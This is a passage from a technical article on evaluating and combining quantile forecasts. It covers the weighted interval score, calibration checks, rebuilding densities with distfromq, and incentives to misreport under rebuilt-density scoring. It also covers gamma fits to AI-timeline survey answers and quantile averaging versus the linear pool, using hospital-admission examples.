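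They also see an advantage in ignoring the far tail, because it makes a score more robust. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues likewise note that the log score is less robust because it severely penalizes occasional misguided forecasts. But one freak outcome can still dominate an average WIS. If the example team's distribution is right, the team can expect a WIS of about 15 in an ordinary week. If a reporting backlog pushed the count to 500, that week would add 411.8 to the total WIS, as much as 27 ordinary weeks, whereas the team's log score for the week would be only about three and a half times its usual value.

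The WIS is robust for comparing teams. However extreme the outcome, the gap between two teams' scores has a limit that depends on how far apart their quantiles are. The gap between their log scores has no such limit, so one unusual week can decide a whole season's ranking. This robustness is a good reason to rank teams by WIS, especially when reported counts are unreliable and the epidemic is hard to predict. But it is not a reason for a hospital to trust the top team's forecast of a one-in-a-thousand week.

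### Many proper scores for one quantile

The pinball loss isn't the only proper score for a quantile. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, start from a known result that, under mild conditions, all such scores have the form

S(q, y) = (1{y < q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)),

where g is any function that never decreases. With g(x) = x this is the pinball loss, and with g(x) = log x it is the pinball loss on the log scale. They then show that every one of these scores is a weighted sum of very simple scores, each tied to a threshold θ. The simple score is zero if the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of θ. If the outcome is above θ and the forecast isn't, the penalty is τ, and in the opposite case it is 1 − τ.

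Each threshold corresponds to a decision. Suppose a hospital will need an extra ward if admissions exceed θ, and opening the ward costs a fortieth as much as needing it and not having it. The hospital should open the ward if its 0.975 quantile is above θ. More generally, if a precaution costs C and needing it but not having it costs L, the right quantile level is 1 − C/L. The simple score is then proportional to the extra cost to the hospital of not knowing the outcome in advance.

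If one forecast is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good under every proper score for that quantile. Otherwise the ranking can depend on the score. Suppose two teams submit these medians:

| | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 50 | 200 |
| Team A | 60 | 150 |
| Team B | 90 | 190 |

Team B's errors add up to 50 and team A's to 60, so B has the better pinball loss. On the log scale the errors are 0.64 for B and 0.47 for A, so A scores better. A hospital that runs out of beds at 75 would have made the right decision in both weeks with A's medians, while B's would have led it to open an unneeded ward in the quiet week. A hospital with a limit of 175 would have done better with B. The pinball loss counts all thresholds equally, and the log scale gives more weight to low ones.

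Ehm and his co-authors recommend plotting the average simple score against θ in a graph they call a Murphy diagram. A hub can draw one for each quantile level from the forecasts it already has. If two teams' curves cross, different users should use different teams' forecasts, which an overall ranking doesn't show.

Scores for full distributions also differ in how they treat imperfect forecasts. Buchweitz and Romano (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that many proper scores, including the log score and the CRPS, penalize an overestimate of a parameter more than an underestimate, or the reverse. The direction can differ between scores. If the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, three forecasts centred in the right place have these expected scores:

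| Standard deviation claimed | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS, 23 levels | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Log score | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.74 |

The honest forecast does best on both scores. Of the other two teams, the one that claimed half the true spread does better on the WIS, and the one that claimed twice the true spread does better on the log score. A hub that ranks teams by WIS is therefore fairly lenient toward overconfidence.

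In *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) try to avoid choosing a score. Their method combines several teams' forecasts into one list of quantiles that should do nearly as well as the best team on every bounded proper quantile score, even if the best team differs from score to score. All these scores are built from the simple threshold scores, so the method only has to track a finite grid of thresholds and quantile levels. Each week it gives more weight to the combinations of threshold, level and team where its own forecasts have done worse than that team's, then chooses the quantiles with the smallest weighted loss in the worst case.

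They tested the method on forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations from 18 teams over 127 weeks, for the states, Washington DC and the whole country. It was comparable to or better than the hub's ensemble, with the largest gains three and four weeks ahead. They chose its learning rate with hindsight for most of these comparisons, although a fixed rate also matched or beat the hub's ensemble on the national data.

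The theoretical guarantee is much weaker at this scale. For scores that can't exceed 1, the bound on how far the method can fall behind the best team is

4 √(log(mNB) / T),

where m is the number of grid points, N the number of levels, B the number of teams and T the number of weeks. With 1,000 grid points and the test's other numbers, the bound is about 1.3, so it rules nothing out. Getting it down to 0.1 would take around 20,000 weeks. The test results are therefore the better reason to take the method seriously. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee wouldn't extend to the log score, which is unbounded and needs a density. Kim and her colleagues say that quantiles may not be enough for scores of that kind.

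### Checking calibration

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. Adiga and colleagues calculate it across places for each date and call a model overconfident if its 80% intervals contain fewer than 80% of the outcomes. With 50 states, a calibrated team's 80% intervals would contain 40 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of about three if the states were independent. But the states aren't independent. A wave that arrives early can put many of them above their intervals in the same week, so coverage on one date is weak evidence about calibration, even with 50 outcomes.

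Interval coverage can also hide a bias. If a team's 90% interval contains 90% of the outcomes but every miss is on the high side, its forecasts are too low. Ray and his co-authors detect this by checking each quantile separately. For each one, they take the share of outcomes at or below it and subtract its level. If the forecasts are calibrated, the differences should all be near zero. If the intervals are too wide, the difference is negative for levels below 0.5 and positive for levels above.

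A histogram of F(y) gives the same information in another form, where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to and including the outcome y. For calibrated continuous forecasts, the values of F(y) spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quantiles show only which bin F(y) falls into, and the 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95 give 20 bins of equal probability. Too many outcomes in both end bins mean that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. A pile on the left means that they are too high, though Bracher and his co-authors have this the wrong way round. In their influenza data, both KCDE and SARIMA were too wide. KCDE's 80% intervals contained every outcome and SARIMA's contained 88%, yet KCDE had the better WIS.

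Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast good. In an example from Ehm and his co-authors, the outcome is a signal plus noise, each with variance 1. One forecaster knows the signal, while another always forecasts the long-run distribution. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Calibration checks also stop at the last quantile. They can show that 3% of outcomes exceeded a team's 0.99 quantile, but not whether the tail beyond it had the right shape.

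Small counts cause a further problem because an outcome often equals several quantiles at once. Suppose a county's admissions follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, and the team forecasts exactly that distribution. The chance of zero is 61%, so every quantile up to level 0.6 is zero. The outcome will be at or below the 0.25 quantile 61% of the time rather than 25%, so a simple coverage check would make a perfect forecast look badly wrong.

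For histograms, Bracher and his co-authors suggest splitting an outcome that equals a quantile among the neighbouring bins. If it equals one quantile, half goes to the bin on each side. If it equals two, the bin between them gets half and the outer bins get a quarter each, and the pattern continues for longer ties. This works well in the middle of the histogram but less well at zero. In the Poisson example, the lowest bin would receive only 2.5% of the outcomes instead of 5%, although the forecast is exactly right. A hub that covers many small counties can therefore expect a dip there even when its forecasts are sound.

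## Rebuilding a full distribution from quantiles

A hospital with 90 free beds wants to know how likely admissions are to exceed 90, but a list of quantiles rarely gives the exact probability. In the running example, the team's 0.80 quantile is 83.2 admissions and its 0.85 quantile is 91.7, so the chance of more than 90 admissions is between 15% and 20%. A single figure requires estimating the distribution between those two quantiles. The team's own distribution gives 15.9%.

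For any count above the top quantile, 174.7, the list shows only that the chance of exceeding it is between 0 and 1%. A planner who wants to know the chance of more than 250 admissions has to assume a shape for the tail. Hubs face the same problem when they draw random samples from a forecast, calculate a log score, or average the teams' probabilities instead of their quantiles.

### From a list to a curve

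*distfromq*, a package for the statistical language R, first looks for repeated values. Suppose a forecast for a small county lists nine values at the levels from 0.1 to 0.9: 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 and 9. The value 3 appears at every level from 0.3 to 0.7, so the package gives exactly 3 a probability of 40%, called a point mass. This is the smallest probability consistent with the list. The forecaster might have given 3 a probability of nearly 60%, because the nearest levels with different values are 0.2 and 0.8.

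The package then sets the point mass aside. It subtracts 0.4 from the levels above 3 and divides all the levels by the remaining 0.6, so the values 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 now have levels of 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. It fits a monotonic cubic spline through these points, which is a chain of cubic curves that passes through every point and never decreases. Because inverting the spline directly can cause numerical problems, the package calculates its height at a grid of values between each pair of neighboring points, 20 in some of its examples, and joins them with straight lines. The slope of the resulting line is the rebuilt density, which looks like a histogram with narrow bars.

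With 23 levels, the curve between the quantiles is rarely a problem. If the software drew straight lines between the example team's quantiles instead of a spline, the log score would be wrong by at most 0.04 for outcomes just above the median, and by up to about 0.5 for outcomes just below the top quantile, where the gap between quantiles is widest. Both errors are small compared with those in the tails.

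Small counts are harder to rebuild. If a county's admissions follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, the package would use the 23 correct quantiles to put 60% on zero, 25% on one and 2.5% on two, and spread the remaining 12.5% between these numbers and above two. The true probabilities of zero, one and two are 60.7%, 30.3% and 7.6%. Rounding each rebuilt value up to the next whole number largely corrects the error, because it raises the probabilities of one and two to 30% and 7.5%.

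If the repeated values are at the end of the list, the package assigns all the remaining probability to the last value instead of using the chosen tail. With a Poisson mean of 0.4, the quantiles at 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99 are all 2, so the rebuilt forecast gives no chance to three or more admissions, which should occur about once in 126 weeks. A log score that used those probabilities would be infinite in such a week, even if the original forecast was exactly right. The package avoids this by returning an error when someone requests the density of a distribution with point masses. FluSight requires teams to submit whole numbers, which creates such repeats in small states even if a team's model is continuous.

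### Solving for the tails

Outside the listed quantiles, the package assumes that the outcome is a stretched and shifted copy of a standard variable Z, so that Y = a + bZ. The user chooses the family of Z, and the normal distribution is the default. If z(τ) is the quantile of Z at level τ, the two outermost quantiles on each side determine the scale b and the location a:

b = (q(0.99) − q(0.975)) / (z(0.99) − z(0.975))

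a = q(0.99) − b z(0.99)

In the example, the numerator is 174.7 − 145.5, or 29.2. For a normal tail, z is 2.326 at the upper level and 1.960 at the lower one, so b is 79.8 and a is −11.0. The 99.9th percentile is then −11.0 + 79.8 × 3.090, or 236 admissions. For a Cauchy tail, the two values of z are 31.8 and 12.7, so b is 1.53 and a is 126.0. The standard Cauchy distribution's 99.9th percentile is 318.3, so the rebuilt one is 126.0 + 1.53 × 318.3, or 613 admissions. For a lognormal tail, the package applies the normal calculation to the logarithms of the quantiles and recovers the team's actual distribution.

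*distfromq* isn't the only software for this job. cmu-delphi's *quantile.quantile_pred* (2025), which documents a function in another R package, describes cubic or linear interpolation between the quantiles and tails that decay exponentially. Users can also set limits, such as a minimum of zero. The table includes an exponential tail through the same two quantiles:

| Upper tail | 99.9th percentile | Log score if the outcome is 400 |
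|---|---|---|
| Normal | 236 | 18.6 |
| Exponential | 248 | 15.1 |
| Lognormal (the team's own) | 256 | 14.1 |
| Cauchy | 613 | 11.9 |

The team itself gives a week with more than 400 admissions a chance of about 1 in 29,000. At the much less extreme 99.9th percentile, the first three families agree to within 20 admissions, so a planner could reasonably use any of them to estimate it. The Cauchy tail seems hard to justify for weekly admissions unless a team has a specific reason to expect such extreme outcomes.

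The rebuilt tail also depends heavily on the 0.975 and 0.99 quantiles, which teams often estimate by simulation. If the 0.99 quantile rises by one admission and the 0.975 quantile stays the same, the rebuilt 99.9th percentile rises by 3.1 with a normal tail and by 16 with a Cauchy tail. If a team runs its model 10,000 times, chance variation in the two quantiles gives the rebuilt percentile a standard deviation of about 8 admissions with a normal tail and 41 with a Cauchy tail.

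The problem is worse with fewer quantile levels. The package's illustration uses the same lognormal distribution but only the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so the upper tail starts at 103.6 admissions. The 99.9th percentile is then 188 with a normal tail and 3,895 with a Cauchy tail. The lower tail can also extend below zero, which is impossible for admissions. A Cauchy tail gives negative counts a probability of about 3% with nine levels and 0.25% with 23, while a normal tail makes that probability negligible.

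For admissions, a lognormal tail is a better default than a normal one because it can't produce negative counts and allows for a long upper tail. But zero has no logarithm, so if a listed quantile is zero, the package puts a point mass at zero and can no longer provide a density. The size of that mass is the highest listed level whose quantile is zero.

### Why scoring a rebuilt density rewards misreporting

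A hub could calculate a log score from the density it rebuilds. The log score is strictly proper for a density that a team submits, but it isn't proper for quantiles that the hub turns into a density.

Suppose the outcome is a share between 0 and 1, and a team believes its density is 2x. The CDF is then x², and the median is the square root of 0.5, or 0.707. The hub asks only for the median m, and spreads half the probability evenly below it and half evenly above it. The density is 0.5/m on the lower side and 0.5/(1 − m) on the upper side, and the team expects the outcome to fall below m with probability m². Its expected log score and the slope of that score are

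E(m) = log 2 + m² log m + (1 − m²) log(1 − m)

dE/dm = 2m log(m / (1 − m)) − 1.

At the true median, the slope of the expected penalty is about 0.25, so the team can lower the penalty it expects by reporting a smaller number. The slope reaches zero at m = 0.677. The team believes the outcome has only a 46% chance of falling below that value.

The team benefits from reporting 0.677 instead of its true median because its density rises steadily, while the hub can build only two flat blocks. Reporting 0.677 produces the blocks that best match the team's beliefs, as measured by the log score. A team that believed in two flat blocks would do best by reporting its true median. A hub that scores rebuilt densities therefore treats teams fairly only if their distributions have the shape it assumes.

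Scoring the rebuilt distribution with the CRPS doesn't solve the problem, and in this example it gives the team an incentive to shift its report in the opposite direction. The team would get its best expected CRPS by reporting a median of about 0.76, well above its true median of 0.707. The pinball loss uses only the reported median, and its expected value is lowest when the team reports 0.707.

In this example the dishonest report improves the expected log score by only 0.004, and with 23 levels a smooth density leaves less room for such gains. But teams can gain much more when outcomes are whole numbers. Suppose the admissions team moves its 0.50 and 0.55 quantiles from 54.6 and 58.1 to 54.9999 and 55.0001. The rebuilt forecast then puts 5% of the probability in a gap 0.0002 wide, so the density there averages 250. If exactly 55 people are admitted, the team's log score is −5.5 instead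 of 4.2. That happens about 1.5% of the time, and the team's scores for nearby counts get worse, but its expected score still improves by about 0.085. Narrowing the gap further would improve the expected score without limit.

A hub can prevent this by scoring the rebuilt probability between 54.5 and 55.5 instead of the density at 55. Moving the two quantiles would then worsen the team's expected score. That removes the worst incentive, but the score still depends on the curve the hub assumes, so the WIS remains better for ranking teams. Rebuilt distributions are safer for uses that don't affect a team's score, such as estimating the chance of running out of beds.

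### Fitting a gamma curve to three answers

A spline needs enough points, but surveys of experts often collect only three per person, so analysts usually fit a standard curve with two adjustable parameters. A prominent example is the survey of AI researchers that the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part.

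The survey asked when AI would reach various milestones. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they thought a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers couldn't average the answers directly because the two groups had answered different questions. They fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve for positive quantities, to each person's three answers and averaged the resulting probabilities for each year. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), another survey of AI researchers, also fitted gamma curves, by least squares.

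Least squares chooses the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities at the three points and the respondent's. In the 2023 survey, the median answers about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans were 5 years for a 10% probability, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one person had given all three answers, a gamma curve fitted this way would match each probability to within about 0.6 percentage points, while a lognormal curve would miss by up to 3.5 points.

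The two curves disagree much more outside the range of the answers. The gamma curve puts the chance of reaching the milestone within one year at about 0.9%, and the lognormal curve at about 0.04%. The chance that it takes more than a century is about 0.6% under the gamma curve and 2.8% under the lognormal. The probabilities these curves give for very early or very late dates therefore depend mostly on the analyst's choice of family.

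Many real answers fit a gamma curve less well, because a two-parameter curve can match any two compatible points exactly but generally not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the survey and judged more than 15% of the least-squares fits to be extremely poor. In the worst ones, the curve passed through two points and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would come within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

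Least squares allows this because it treats all gaps in probability alike. Moving a probability from 90% to 99.98% costs the same as moving it from 50% to 59.98%, although only the first change almost rules something out. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead,

−[p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)],

where p is the respondent's probability and r is the fitted one. Measured by how far this exceeds its minimum at r = p, the first change is about 26 times as bad as the second. The log loss avoided the extreme misfits, though for most respondents the two methods gave similar curves.

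### Other ways to complete an expert's answers

The log loss changes which errors matter most, but a gamma curve still can't pass through most sets of three points. Adamczewski prefers flexible curves, built by interpolation, that match every answer exactly. That seems right for surveys, because the organisers have no strong reason to think experts' beliefs follow a gamma distribution, and respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers. But the flexible curves still have to assume a shape beyond the outermost answers. The algorithm used to fit Adamczewski's curves is also proprietary, although the fitted results are public.

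Bayesian quantile matching keeps a standard family but treats the quantiles as if they came from a sample of N observations. In such a sample, the share of the true distribution that lies below the reported quantile varies around τ with a standard deviation of roughly

√(τ(1 − τ)/N).

With N = 100, this is 5 percentage points at the median but 1 point at the 0.99 quantile. The method therefore tolerates larger errors in the middle than in the tails, much as the log loss does. It also produces a range of plausible parameters instead of a single curve, so an analyst can see how uncertain the rebuilt tail is within the chosen family of distributions.

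This works well for quantiles that summarise data, such as the quartiles in a medical paper that also reports the number of patients. It is harder to justify for forecasts. A team's 0.99 quantile expresses a belief, so there is no real sample size and the analyst has to choose N. A large N makes the parameters look precise even if the distribution family is wrong. Wadsworth and colleagues study how well single standard distributions can approximate hub forecasts, a question that matters more for hubs that might collect formulas directly.

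Roger Cooke's method for combining expert judgements gives every distribution a lower and an upper limit, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a family for the tails. Experts usually provide their 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 quantiles. To set the limits, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave and extends it at each end, typically by 10% of its width. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles, and between the outermost quantiles and the limits. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts do this on a log scale.

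Suppose the example team, whose 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are 24.0 and 124.3, is one of several experts. If the lowest value from any expert is 20 and the highest is 200, the extended range is 2 to 218. The team's upper 5% of probability is spread evenly from 124.3 to 218, which puts its 99.9th percentile at 216. If another expert raises the highest value to 400, the upper limit becomes 438 and the team's 99.9th percentile doubles to 432, although its own answers haven't changed.

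That is strange for a forecast of extremes, but it does less harm to the method's own scoring. Cooke's calibration score counts how often the known answers to test questions fall between an expert's quantiles, so it doesn't depend on the density in the tails. He also scores how informative each expert is, and that score does depend on the limits, but all the experts share them. A forecasting hub would have more trouble with the method, because it would give any outcome beyond the limits a probability of zero.

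### How much the curve changes the survey's results

The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and there the curve has to extend much further. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. These answers give very little information about when the chance would reach 50%. Several standard curves pass exactly through the second and third answers:

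| Curve | Chance within 10 years | Chance by 2116 | Years until the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 28% | 142 |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 26% | 159 |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 22% | 229 |

All three curves are also close to the respondent's answer of 0% within 10 years. But the implied date by which the respondent gives full automation a 50% chance differs by 87 years between the Weibull and lognormal curves.

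The survey's published dates are less fragile. Grace and colleagues report that the averaged forecast reaches 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones, tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves, and switched between least squares and the log loss. None of this changed the overall forecast much. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough.

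The table points to a further reason. The organisers averaged the probabilities for each year, not the dates at which individual curves reach 50%. In 2116, when the averaged forecast for occupations reaches 50%, the three curves differ by only about five percentage points. Switching from a gamma to a lognormal curve moves the respondent's median by 70 years but changes their contribution to the average by only about four points. For tasks, the choice of curve matters even less at the 50% mark. The median answers were 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years, so finding when the forecast reaches 50% takes hardly any extrapolation.

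The wording of the questions had a much larger effect. For the milestone about tasks, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years when people gave probabilities for fixed periods, and after 17 years when they gave dates for fixed probabilities. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, although doing every task seems to include doing every occupation. An organiser with time for only one improvement would do better to test the questions than to refine the curves. But curves that pass through people's answers are still worth choosing for anyone who wants to use individual answers or the early and late ends of the forecast.

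## Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

A hub can average several teams' distributions in two directions. Quantile averaging fixes a level, such as 0.975, and averages the values that the teams gave for it. The linear pool fixes a value, such as 110 admissions, and averages the probabilities that the outcome will not exceed it. On a graph of the teams' CDFs, with values along the bottom and probabilities up the side, quantile averaging works horizontally and the pool works vertically. If team i has the CDF Fᵢ, the quantiles qᵢ(τ) and the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the two combinations are

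quantile average: q(τ) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ(τ)

linear pool: F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x).

Statisticians also call quantile averaging Vincentization, after S. B. Vincent, who used it in a 1912 thesis. The examples below give every team the same weight.

### Two normal forecasts

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two normal distributions. Suppose they are two teams' forecasts of weekly admissions. Team A's forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and team B's has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles at level 0.975, which are 119.6 and 129.8, gives 124.7. Averaging their probabilities of 110 or fewer admissions, which are 84% for team A and 2% for team B, gives 43%.

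Each team's quantile is its mean plus its standard deviation times z(τ), the standard normal quantile, so the average at every level is

½(100 + 10z) + ½(120 + 5z) = 110 + 7.5z.

This is another normal distribution. The pool has the same mean but a very different shape, with one hump near 100 and another near 120:

| | Team A | Team B | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
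| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Median | 100 | 120 | 110 | 113.3 |
| 95% interval | 80.4 to 119.6 | 110.2 to 129.8 | 95.3 to 124.7 | 83.6 to 128.3 |
| Chance of 105 to 115 | 24% | 16% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of more than 125 | 0.6% | 16% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

The quantile average puts half its probability between 105 and 115, although each team put less than a quarter there. For a hospital that runs out of beds at 125, the forecast risk is more than three times as high in the pool as in the quantile average.

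Hubs that collect quantiles defaulted to averaging them because it takes only simple arithmetic. All the teams report values at the same levels, so the ensemble's 0.975 quantile is the mean of the teams' 0.975 quantiles. Averaging probabilities requires every team's probability at the same value, which a quantile list rarely contains. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) counts the COVID-19 Forecast Hub among the users of quantile averaging. Cooke notes that people often choose it to summarise experts' answers without adding assumptions, although he knows of no guidance that recommends this.

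With bins, averaging row by row gives a linear pool, because the rows hold probabilities instead of values. A hub that switched from bins to quantiles and kept averaging row by row would therefore have changed, perhaps unintentionally, how its ensemble treats disagreement.

### Why the quantile average is never more spread out

To draw a number from the pool, one picks a team at random and then draws from that team's forecast. If team i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the pool has mean μ, the expected squared distance of team i's draws from μ is σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)². Averaging over the teams gives the pool's variance:

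Var(pool) = Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)².

The first term is the average of the teams' variances, and the second measures how far apart their means are. In the example they are 62.5 and 100, so the pool's variance is 162.5 and its standard deviation is about 12.7.

To draw from the quantile average, one picks a level at random, reads off every team's quantile at that level and averages them. Each team's quantile at a random level follows that team's own distribution, so the result is an average of variables that rise and fall together. The standard deviation of an average can't exceed the average of the standard deviations, and the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. It follows that

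Var(quantile average) ≤ (Σ wᵢ σᵢ)² ≤ Σ wᵢ σᵢ² ≤ Var(pool).

The example's numbers are 56.25, 56.25, 62.5 and 162.5.

The variance of the quantile average does not depend on the distance between the teams' means, which is central to Cooke's objection. If team B's mean were 200 instead of 120, the quantile average would be centred on 150 and still have a standard deviation of 7.5, even though both teams considered values in that range practically impossible. The pool's standard deviation would rise to 50.6.

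Cooke also shows that the density of the quantile average at each level is the harmonic mean of the teams' densities at their own quantiles. A harmonic mean is weighted toward the smallest number, which he offers as a possible reason for overconfidence. That explanation seems weaker, because the team with the lowest density at a given level has the most spread-out forecast there. At the median, the densities are 0.040 for team A and 0.080 for team B, and their harmonic mean of 0.053 is closer to the density of A, the less certain team. A better explanation for the narrowness is that the spread of the quantile average leaves out the distance between the teams' means.

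### Noise to cancel or uncertainty to keep

Suppose teams A and B use the same model but estimate it from different samples of hospitals. Their means differ by chance, so there is no reason to favor either 100 or 120 over a value in between. Averaging the quantiles cancels some of the noise. Now suppose team A assumes that a new variant has not arrived and team B assumes that it has. Admissions will probably be near 100 or near 120. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities, while averaging the quantiles produces a forecast concentrated on 110, which neither team expects.

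Howerton and colleagues argue that an organiser should choose between the methods by deciding which of these situations is closer to the truth. This matters most for scenario projections, which estimate what would happen under stated assumptions, such as a particular vaccination campaign. The assumptions may never come true, so organisers can't simply check which method worked better in the past.

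They tested the idea by simulating outbreaks in a population of 1,000, using four models with different transmission rates. In one version, two of the models assumed that immunity wanes after 26 weeks on average, and the other two assumed that it lasts. If the infection died out after one wave, the year's total could fall between 500 and 1,000 cases; if it kept circulating, the total could fall between 1,500 and 2,000. The quantile average had a hump between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that neither scenario would produce. The pool had the better CRPS for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

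The result was different for the highest weekly count. The peak came in the first wave, before waning immunity could matter, so the models disagreed mainly because their transmission rates differed. The quantile average scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. Each method therefore did best where its assumptions held. But the simulated outcomes came from the same kind of model as the forecasts, so a hub can't use the test to learn which kind of disagreement its own teams have. A single set of forecasts may also contain both kinds, and in this test the same models needed different methods for the two targets.

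The CRPS shows what each method gains from disagreement. At any value x, let a and b be the gaps between the two teams' CDFs and the step at the outcome. The pool's gap is their average, and

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

The difference a − b is the difference between the two CDFs, so it doesn't depend on the outcome. When we add up over all values, the pool's CRPS is better than the average of the teams' scores by the same amount whatever the outcome, here 2.97. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves this for a large family of scores and any number of teams.

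The gain from averaging quantiles depends on the outcome. At each level, the averaged quantile's pinball loss is lower than the teams' average loss only if the outcome falls between the teams' lowest and highest quantiles. Otherwise, the two losses are equal.

| CRPS if the outcome is | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of teams A and B | 16.6 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 15.8 |
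| Quantile average | 15.8 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 15.8 |
| Linear pool | 13.6 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 12.8 |

Quantile averaging scores clearly better than the pool when the outcome is 110 and slightly better when it is 100, but the pool scores better at the other three outcomes. A hub that averages quantiles assumes that the outcome will usually fall between its teams' forecasts.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

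It seems natural that combining calibrated forecasts should give another calibrated forecast, but in general it doesn't. Suppose the outcome is the sum of three independent parts,

Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε,

each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One team knows X₁ and forecasts a normal distribution with mean X₁ and variance 2, which is right given what it knows. The other team knows X₂ and does the same with that.

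Both combinations have the mean (X₁ + X₂)/2, which misses the outcome by (X₁ + X₂)/2 + ε. This error has variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The pool's variance is the teams' average variance, 2, plus a term for the distance between their means, which averages 0.5. The total averages 2.5, compared with an error variance of 1.5, so the pool is much wider than it should be.

Disagreement adds 0.5 to the pool's variance. It also makes the squared error of the pool's mean 0.5 lower than the average for the teams' means, because the teams' errors partly cancel. The pool's stated variance therefore exceeds its actual squared error by twice the disagreement. Krüger proves the same result for the CRPS. If the teams are on average as accurate as their forecasts imply, a pool with fixed weights is too cautious by twice their expected disagreement.

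Quantile averaging only reduces the problem. In this example it gives a variance of 2, which is still more than 1.5, and Krüger shows that under mild conditions such averages are too spread out, though no more so than the pool. A user who saw only the quantile average could improve it by doubling its mean and halving its variance. This is because the average's mean is only half of X₁ + X₂, while someone who knew both X₁ and X₂ would forecast a mean of X₁ + X₂ and a variance of 1.

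The comparison changes if the teams are overconfident. If both had stated a variance of 1 instead of 2, the pool's variance would average 1.5, matching its actual error, while the quantile average would have a variance of 1 and be too narrow. The pool's extra width can therefore compensate for the teams' overconfidence.

### Computing a pool from quantiles

Software has to estimate each team's CDF before it can form a pool from quantile lists. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) describes how hubEnsembles, the hubverse's package for combining forecasts, does this. The package rebuilds each team's distribution with *distfromq*, takes values from it, combines all the teams' values and calculates the required quantiles. In the package's code (*R/linear_pool_quantile.R*), the values are about 10,000 evenly spaced quantiles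 from each rebuilt distribution, not random draws, so running it twice gives the same answer.

The assumed tails have little effect on the quantiles that a hub publishes. In the two-team example with the usual 23 levels, the pool's 0.99 quantile is 130.4. That is below team B's highest listed quantile, 131.6, so B's listed quantiles determine its distribution closely at that point. But it is above team A's highest, 123.3, so the software has to assume how much of A's last 1% lies above 130.4. Depending on that assumption, the pool's 0.99 quantile can range only from 130.3, if none of A's last 1% lies that high, to 131.6, if all of it lies above team B's 0.99 quantile.

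The pool depends on the assumed tails beyond every team's last quantile, just as a single rebuilt forecast does. The pool's chance of more than 150 admissions is about 1 in 7 million with normal tails and 1 in 600 with Cauchy tails. Its variance also depends on the tails, and isn't finite with Cauchy tails.

### What happens with real forecasts

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, make the best-known case for averaging quantiles. They compared the two methods on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The second result is surprising because the quantile average is even narrower than the pool. Lichtendahl and colleagues suggest that the shape of the quantile average may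 help. If all the forecasts are normal, for instance, so is their quantile average, whereas a pool may have several humps that the true distribution lacks.

Cooke reached the opposite conclusion using 49 studies in which 530 experts gave quantiles for 580 questions with known answers. At the 5% significance level, a test based on his calibration score rejected the quantile average in 28 studies and the equally weighted pool in two. A perfectly calibrated method would fail in two or three of the 49 by chance. At the stricter 0.1% level, the quantile average failed in 15 studies and the pool in one.

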